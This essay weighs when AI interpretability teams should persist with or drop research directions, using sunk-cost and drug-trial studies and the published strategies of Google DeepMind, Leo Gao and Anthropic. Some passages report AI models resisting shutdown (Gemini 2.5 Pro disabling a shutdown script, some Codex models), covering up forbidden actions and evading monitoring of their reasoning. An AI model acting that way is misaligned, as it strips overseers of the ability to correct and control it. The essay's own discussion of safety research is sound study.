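In the data from Azoulay and colleagues, HHMI scientists changed topics more than the comparison group did. HHMI funds people instead of projects, which lets them leave an approach quickly when it fails. It tolerates failed projects without requiring anyone to continue them, so the results are not a case for sticking with a struggling research direction. The paper does open with a story that favors persistence. In 1980 NIH reviewers advised Mario Capecchi to drop a project on altering genes in mammalian cells, but he put almost everything into it and later shared a Nobel Prize. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that this story may be atypical, and memorable revivals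 like it make case histories misleading.

This is a reason for an interpretability lab to judge researchers over several years while letting them stop individual projects early. The right evaluation period may be shorter than in biology, since interpretability experiments are faster.

### Staying too long

A *sunk cost* is money or effort that people have spent and cannot get back. It should not affect what they do next, but it often does. For *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Arkes and Blumer sold season tickets to a university theatre and gave randomly chosen buyers a discount. Buyers who paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season than those who got the discount, although everyone held the same tickets.

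People find it harder to abandon a project they chose themselves. *Excess Commitment in R&D* (Guenzel and Liu, 2024) describes a 1976 laboratory experiment by Staw in which people decided how much to fund an imaginary research project. They committed more if they had chosen the project themselves, and bad news increased their commitment. Psychologists call this *escalation of commitment*.

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell this mistake from a sound decision to continue, because past spending can bring a project closer to completion. In the earlier worked example, full pursuit cost 15 and had a net value of 5, less than the alternative's 8. If the team has already spent 10 of the 15, it has only 5 left to spend, so the net value of finishing rises to 15. Continuing is then better than switching to the alternative, even though starting would have been wrong.

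Guenzel and Liu used delays to get around this difficulty. They collected more than 10,000 clinical trial projects by American drug companies and looked at what happened after a phase of testing ended later than planned. A late project is no nearer to completion than one that finished the same phase on time, but it has cost more. Companies stopped 31% of projects at this point on average. A typical increase in delay (one standard deviation) lowered that share by about four percentage points.

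Delays had no relation to several measures of a drug's quality, which suggests they did not reflect extra care that made the drug more promising. The result also held for delays caused by crowding at hospitals that run trials, which is unrelated to the drug. The effect was twice as strong when the same chief executive was in charge at the start and end of the phase. Companies with delayed projects started fewer new ones. The harm to patients is less clear, since some of the extra persistence brought drugs to market for diseases that had no treatment.

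Another reason to continue a project is having no other to work on. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) followed 235 cancer drugs from Phase I (a small trial mainly of safety) to Phase II (which also tests whether the drug works) and Phase III (a large, expensive trial). It compared established companies with young ones that had only a drug or two in development.

| Type of company | Drugs moved from Phase I to Phase II | Patients whose tumours shrank in Phase II | Drugs moved from Phase II to Phase III |
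|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 45.3% | 12% | 34.9% |
| Young | 61.4% | 6% | 13.6% |
| Young, with large cash reserves | 75.6% | 4% | 3.2% |

Guedj and Scharfstein conclude that managers of young companies are reluctant to stop their only project because they might lose the company too. The figures for young companies with plenty of cash support this, since those companies were not forced to choose.

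But reluctance cannot be the whole explanation. Out of every 100 drugs, the established companies took about 16 into Phase III and the young ones about 8. If both had started with equally good drugs, the young companies should not have had half as many reach Phase III just because they moved more into Phase II. They probably had weaker drugs or ran their trials less well. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, an analysis of more than 3,000 drug projects, warns about such comparisons because companies choose which compounds to test, partly for commercial reasons.

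In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) found that drug companies became more than twice as likely to stop a project after a competitor's failure with the same technology in the same market. Failures that had less in common with the company's own project mattered less, as they should. Nobody knows how many of the stopped projects would have worked, so some companies may have stopped too soon.

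Persisting too long is probably even easier in interpretability, where a direction has no agreed final test. A group with only one method is in much the same position as a company with one drug, and its members' skills and reputations may depend on that method. A lab with several methods can more easily drop one. If possible, someone who did not choose the direction should help decide whether to continue it.

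### Why switching can look costly while people still stay too long

Studies of pivots suggest that people who switch do worse, and studies of sunk costs suggest that people should stop more often. Both can be right, because people who switch differ from people who are hesitating over whether to stop.

Suppose a new direction is worth 10 to researchers already working on it, but others lose 3 by switching to it, so they get 7. Three equally large groups of researchers have old directions worth 10, 6 and 2. Because people dislike giving things up, they switch only if they expect to gain at least 2.

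| Value of old direction | Value after switching | Choice | Result | Best possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | Stay | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 7 | Stay | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | Switch | 7 | 7 |

Every switcher gained 5, and the middle group should have switched too. Comparing switchers with those who stayed makes switching look like a mistake, because the switchers end up with 7 and the others with an average of 8. Researchers who make this comparison will miss the gains unless they know what each person would otherwise have achieved.

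Levitt (2021), in *Heads or Tails*, came close to measuring that for people who could not make up their minds. Volunteers facing decisions such as whether to leave a job or end a relationship tossed a virtual coin. They did not have to follow the result, but those assigned to make a change were more likely to do so. On important decisions, they were also happier six months later than those assigned to carry on as before. Because the toss was random, the two groups should have been alike at the start.

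The experiment supports advising people who have wavered for a long time between staying and leaving to lean towards leaving. It doesn't show that people who are confident in what they are doing should change. It is also a limited guide to research, because it measured the volunteers' self-reported happiness rather than useful results, and somebody willing to toss a coin may already be half-persuaded to leave.

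Whether to switch also depends on how far the team would have to move. In the worked example, pursuing the old direction without another test beats an alternative worth 8 only if the team's confidence in the old direction is above 23%. If the alternative is in an unfamiliar field and moving there would halve its value, the threshold drops to 19%. A team with 20% confidence should therefore switch to a nearby method but not to a distant field. Most choices between interpretability methods involve nearby moves, so the pivot penalty is a weak reason to stay with a failing method.

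### Predicting which idea will work

A team could avoid some of these costs if it could tell in advance which ideas would succeed. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested this by asking human experts and language models which of two ideas for reaching the same research goal had performed better on a set of benchmarks. On ideas about language processing, the experts were right 48.9% of the time, about as often as guessing. Leading language models of early 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, also did no better than chance, even when they could look up related papers.

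A model the researchers trained on the results of past comparisons did much better, scoring 64.4% on the questions given to the experts and 77% on the full test. It scored 63.6% on unpublished ideas, which could not have been in its training data. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained in a similar way match or beat leading general-purpose ones. The paper covers only language processing and does not show that choosing ideas with such a model leads to better research.

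Even 64% accuracy would be useful if it carried over to research directions. If a forecaster recognised both good and bad directions 64% of the time, an unfavourable forecast would lower a team's confidence in a direction from 20% to about 12%. The forecast would fall between the weak and strong tests described earlier and require almost no resources.

Interpretability is a difficult case for such forecasters, though. They learn from published methods with scores on shared benchmarks, so their training data largely lacks failed, unpublished ideas. They also predict which idea will score higher now, whereas a team deciding whether to abandon a direction needs to know whether it could eventually work. Interpretability also has no shared score for how well people understand a network. A trained forecaster may soon be worth consulting on a narrow question, such as which of two probes will better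 detect harmful requests. When a team is choosing between whole directions, the experts' 48.9% is a reason to trust a quick, well-designed experiment over anyone's confident opinion.

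## The rules and changes of course that interpretability teams have published

In December 2025, nine months after cutting back its work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a procedure based on its preference for quick experiments and recommended it to the rest of the field. That same month, OpenAI's Leo Gao defended committing to research that may take much longer to produce results. A year later, Anthropic's team announced its own change of course. These researchers have seen much the same evidence, but they disagree about how long to wait for a result.

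### How Google DeepMind decides when to stop

The procedure begins with a goal that would directly help make advanced AI safe, which the team calls a *North Star*. One of Nanda's examples is to stop models from believing they are being tested. Researchers cannot yet measure success on future models, so they choose a proxy task on a current one. They then try every method that might work, starting with simple, quick ones such as writing a better prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, steering, or training a linear probe. They build something more complicated only if the standard methods fail.

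One of the team's investigations needed only the first two of these. Researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro maths problems and warned it that it would shut down before finishing them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and let the shutdown happen. When the researchers stated that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with that instruction, so confusion may not explain every case.

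A researcher can also start from curiosity instead of a task, but Google DeepMind recommends more safeguards for such projects:

- Start in a setting that is likely to matter for several reasons. Toy models and very small language models don't count, because their quirks may not carry over to larger ones.
- Fix the length of the exploration in advance, and stop every few days to ask what the main finding is.
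- When the time is up, look for a proxy task that the findings help with, ideally while talking to someone outside the project.
- If there is no such task, drop the work or set one extension with its own time limit. Do not extend twice.

The proxy task can be as simple as correctly predicting what an intervention will do, and the researcher may choose it after seeing the findings. The team aims to get a good signal within two weeks on whether an approach is working, and drops the approach if it shows no promise. It calls this target ambitious and makes an exception for areas where feedback is slow, such as designing new architectures. It advises anyone who goes through several rounds of exploration without validating anything to move to a project with a fixed task.

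The two-week limit and the proxy task guard against different mistakes. A time limit ends work that produces nothing, but early SAE research produced readable features and steadily improving scores, so it would have passed a two-week check easily. The team lacked a result that could show whether SAEs would make models readable in general. In the first six months, it established that nothing broke when researchers applied SAEs to much larger models, but it admits that it learned little about that question. The team also thinks it would have struggled to reach a confident decision without proxy tasks such as detecting harmful requests.

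### Breakthroughs, bad proxies and quick wins

Commenting on the post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that nobody can plan the most important breakthroughs this way. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had them, and that a rule favouring work likely to prove useful within ten years might have led them to work on something else. Ngo considered pragmatic interpretability more principled than much other safety research, but still saw it as a step towards a field that no longer tries to solve the problem. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from gradual improvements.

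Google DeepMind's interpretability team concedes that undirected exploration may produce the most important insights, and that strict time limits may sacrifice some of them. Its members agree that some people should do this work, but disagree about how much of it the field needs. They also think researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it, so an additional researcher should usually choose something more practical.

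That reply depends on how many people already do each kind of work, and the team admits it has trouble telling whether ambitious reverse engineering is overcrowded. As in Kitcher's model, a researcher could be right to leave a crowded direction and to join an empty one. The examples of Newton and Darwin don't settle the matter either, because equally curious people who found nothing have been forgotten.

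Proxy tasks can also mislead. The team gives the example of a lie detector that only recognises explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. It would score perfectly on a test made of such cases but miss a model that deceives people strategically. Even a task the team admires, in which researchers looked for a model's hidden goal, has a similar flaw. A small share of the documents in the researchers' dataset were obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. The team's remedy is to keep looking for ways that success on the task could fail to reflect progress towards the goal, and to change the task when they find one.

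This remedy mostly protects against false encouragement, but a badly chosen task can also make a team drop something useful. If Google DeepMind had judged SAEs only by how well they detect known concepts, it would have missed their value for suggesting unexpected ones.

The objection about quick wins is harder to answer, because the right limit depends on how soon good ideas show promise. Suppose a team gives an idea a 20% chance of being good, and bad ideas show a false sign of promise within two weeks 10% of the time. If good ideas take one week on average to show their first sign, with the same chance at every moment until it appears, only 14% of them will have shown nothing after two weeks. A team that has seen nothing by then should lower its confidence to about 4%. If good ideas take eight weeks on average, 78% will have shown nothing after two weeks, and the team's confidence should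 fall only to 18%, which gives it little reason to drop the idea.

In reply, the team says that people can treat the limit as a check after two weeks and continue if they still have ideas or see progress. The team also lets them try one approach to a hard problem for two weeks and then another, so that they don't abandon the problem too hastily. But having more ideas is a weak condition for continuing, because a committed researcher nearly always has some. The ban on a second extension makes the procedure a stopping rule, and the reply partly gives up that ban.

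### Leo Gao's case for long bets

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which gives his personal view, Gao argues that researchers should keep trying to understand neural networks fully. He compares the pragmatic approach to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time, which shows only a little of what the program is doing and can mislead. Full understanding is more like using a debugger, which lets a programmer inspect everything as the program runs and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects full understanding to matter most when a model's outward behaviour fits two explanations, such as scheming and confusion.

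Gao also argues that future systems may look very different from today's, and that someone who understands why a safety technique works is more likely to know when it will stop working. He thinks many pragmatic techniques will definitely break at some point.

He also argues that ambitious work does provide feedback, and describes two ways to get it. Researchers can explain in words when a feature is active, replace its real activations with ones predicted from the explanation, and measure how much worse the model performs. They can also test a proposed explanation of a circuit by *causal scrubbing*, which means swapping in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies the swap should make no difference. If the model's behaviour changes anyway, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

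Every method currently scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of these tests. Gao takes this as a sign that the field has plenty of room to improve, and notes that it forces researchers to use weaker tests for now. It also discourages them from raising their standards, because a circuit that passes a harder test may look no more impressive in a paper than an earlier one that passed an easier test. He wants the field to reward rigour more.

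A test that every method fails cannot help anyone decide which direction to abandon. That decision has to rest on weaker tests, and both the circuits in Gao's weight-sparse models and the neuron descriptions by Tigges and colleagues did fairly well on them. Explaining a whole model at once would be much harder, since errors in thousands of explanations could add up.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that the potential payoff justifies a long wait. Gao says full understanding might be impossible, but research exists to make big bets with big payoffs. A larger payoff does justify more patience, though perhaps less than one would expect. In the earlier worked example, a team should stop after two straight failures if success is worth 100, and after four if it is worth 1,000. The difference is small because each failure cuts the odds of success by a factor of 4.5. This calculation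 assumes that the tests are informative and independent, so Gao's case depends more on how progress is measured than on the size of the payoff. His essay names measures of progress but does not say what result, or lack of results, would lead him to stop.

Commenters on the essay disagreed about whether the aim makes sense. One argued that a model absorbs more detail from the world than any person could hold, and that even a full answer to one question would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. If researchers settle for answers that are only more reliable than before, the ambitious approach starts to resemble the pragmatic one. Another commenter worried that the pragmatic approach's warning signals can only be so useful, because using a signal to correct a model gives the model an incentive to hide from it. This commenter would call an ambitious method promising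 if it could lead somewhere after ten years of work, perhaps with a great deal of AI labour, and by that standard two disappointing years are very weak evidence against a method.

### Nanda's doubts and the claim that failure was foreseeable

Nanda's doubts come partly from which methods have been useful so far. The steering direction that suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness that it was being tested came from one pair of prompts, and he said the long effort towards near-complete understanding had contributed nothing to it. SAEs did not beat this simple steering method either, though researchers had hoped they would find cleaner directions for concepts.

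Google DeepMind also gives a technical reason, which is that the new entries in larger SAEs capture concepts that smaller ones had left in their errors. This suggests that the errors contain real structure and not just noise. The team thinks a network has some readable structure, which accounts for the main influences on its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Interpretability has made progress on the readable structure but very little on the rules of thumb. The team says it cannot rule out that more time and money would change this.

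Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the outcome was "entirely foreseeable" without the experiments. Commenting on the post, he wrote that he had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years and had therefore left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 agenda for the field. He blamed a culture that deferred too much to a few admired researchers, naming Chris Olah.

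Hendrycks deserves some credit for acting on his doubts in advance. But most research directions disappoint. If a fifth of them succeed, a critic who dismissed every one would be right 80% of the time without being able to tell good directions from bad. Hendrycks's record would be better evidence if it included specific predictions, such as that SAEs would lose to linear probes but help auditors find hidden goals. His complaint about deference is easier to act on. When many people in a field follow a few leaders, each new person adds less independent evidence, as in the information cascade with the marbles.

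### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic had been one of the main groups pursuing the ambitious programme. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2025 that the company and the field had spent several years trying to create something like a highly accurate MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. He said recent breakthroughs had convinced him that they were on the right track.

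By December 2026 this was no longer the interpretability team's main focus. According to Lindsey, its priorities had shifted over the preceding year towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned thinking that a model does not put into words and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does basic science, including research on how models think and how their training generalises, but it works at several levels of abstraction instead of only splitting a network into its smallest parts. Anthropic's list of recent work includes natural language autoencoders and a study of why language models sometimes act as if they have emotions.

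Lindsey puts new needs first among the reasons. Safety researchers rely heavily on reading models' written reasoning, which is becoming less dependable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was thinking when it acted, which is a natural question for interpretability researchers. Another concern is that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

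These reasons raise the value of the alternative, and none of them is a failed test of the old programme. They can justify a move even if confidence in the old direction has not changed. In the worked example, a team has a 30% chance of achieving a result worth 100, and the work uses resources worth 15. The expected net value is 30 − 15 = 15, so the team should continue if its alternative is worth 8 and leave if the alternative rises to 20. Better tools probably contributed too, since the newer methods gave the team something useful to move to. Disappointment may also have contributed, given how SAEs performed elsewhere, but an outsider should treat the announcement as only weak evidence that full understanding is out of reach.

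It is not a fully independent second opinion on Google DeepMind's decision either. Lindsey commented on drafts of both the DeepMind post and Gao's essay, and Nanda commented on Gao's. They know one another's arguments well, so two large teams moving in the same direction within a year is weaker evidence than two independent decisions would be.

Some published changes of course run the other way, such as Cammarata's call, two months before the Anthropic update, for a return to neurons.

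### Objective tasks during the work or only at the end

Lindsey's group at Anthropic also works differently from Nanda's. As Google DeepMind describes it, the group picks an interesting question or a strange behaviour and tries whatever seems worth trying, including features, probes and steering, until it understands it. It often then turns the result into a practical task as a final check. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for this check but not particularly helpful during the research, and is wary of focusing on them too much.

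The DeepMind team considers Lindsey's group unusually successful at exploration and thinks the group's circumstances justify looser limits on curiosity, but does not expect the same to apply to many readers. This exception is awkward because the DeepMind post opens with the group's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of the pragmatic approach, though the group does not follow that approach's rules closely.

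The example still supports part of the procedure. Anthropic's existing tests had stopped working, so the researchers had a clear problem and a number that would change if they solved it. They also used a very simple method. The example doesn't support a fixed two-week limit or choosing the task before the exploration starts.

### Advice against switching too often

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* (2020) that switching problems too often is a more common mistake than switching too rarely. A new idea looks attractive when the current one is going slowly, but it usually needs sustained effort too. He suggests reserving a fixed share of time, such as one day a week, for ideas outside the main project. Google DeepMind, by contrast, thinks many researchers persist too long on unproductive work.

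The two pieces of advice are partly about different things. Schulman worries about researchers who leave one problem for another before giving either a proper try, while the DeepMind procedure allows someone to keep the same problem for years and change only the method. They may also be meant for different people. A new student surrounded by exciting papers has more temptations to switch than a team that has built its own tools and reputation around one method.

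A time limit can guard against both quitting too early and persisting too long if a team treats it as a minimum as well as a maximum. The AI agent that Kirgis and colleagues tested might have found something better if it had committed to using all its planned exploration time. A person who made the same commitment would not switch to a more attractive idea in the first week unless something showed that the current one could not work.

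### Which rules have outcome data behind them

The rule to try simple methods first has the most support, because simple methods beat SAEs in most published comparisons on known concepts. Those experiments didn't test whether following the rule helps teams, but a team that follows it will at least avoid building something complicated that performs worse than a linear probe.

The evidence for proxy tasks is one Google DeepMind team's experience with SAEs. The team learned much more after it started using such tasks, and the explanation for this is plausible. But the team chose those tasks after months of working with SAEs, and nobody knows how many good methods similar tasks would have rejected.

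Guenzel and Liu's study of delayed drug trials indirectly supports bringing in someone from outside the project. In the study, companies that had changed chief executive were less reluctant to stop.

The two-week target, the single extension, Schulman's advice and Gao's confidence in long bets are all based only on experience. Anthropic's 6-to-18-month horizon is too new to judge. If it works as intended, research that began when Lindsey announced the horizon should start to affect safety work between June 2027 and June 2028.

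A team could test its time limit by continuing a few randomly chosen projects that it would otherwise drop and recording how many succeed. A small lab would learn only a little from this. If it continued eight such projects and all eight failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 31% at the 95% confidence level. Thirty failures out of thirty would lower that limit to about 10%, so several labs would probably have to pool their results.
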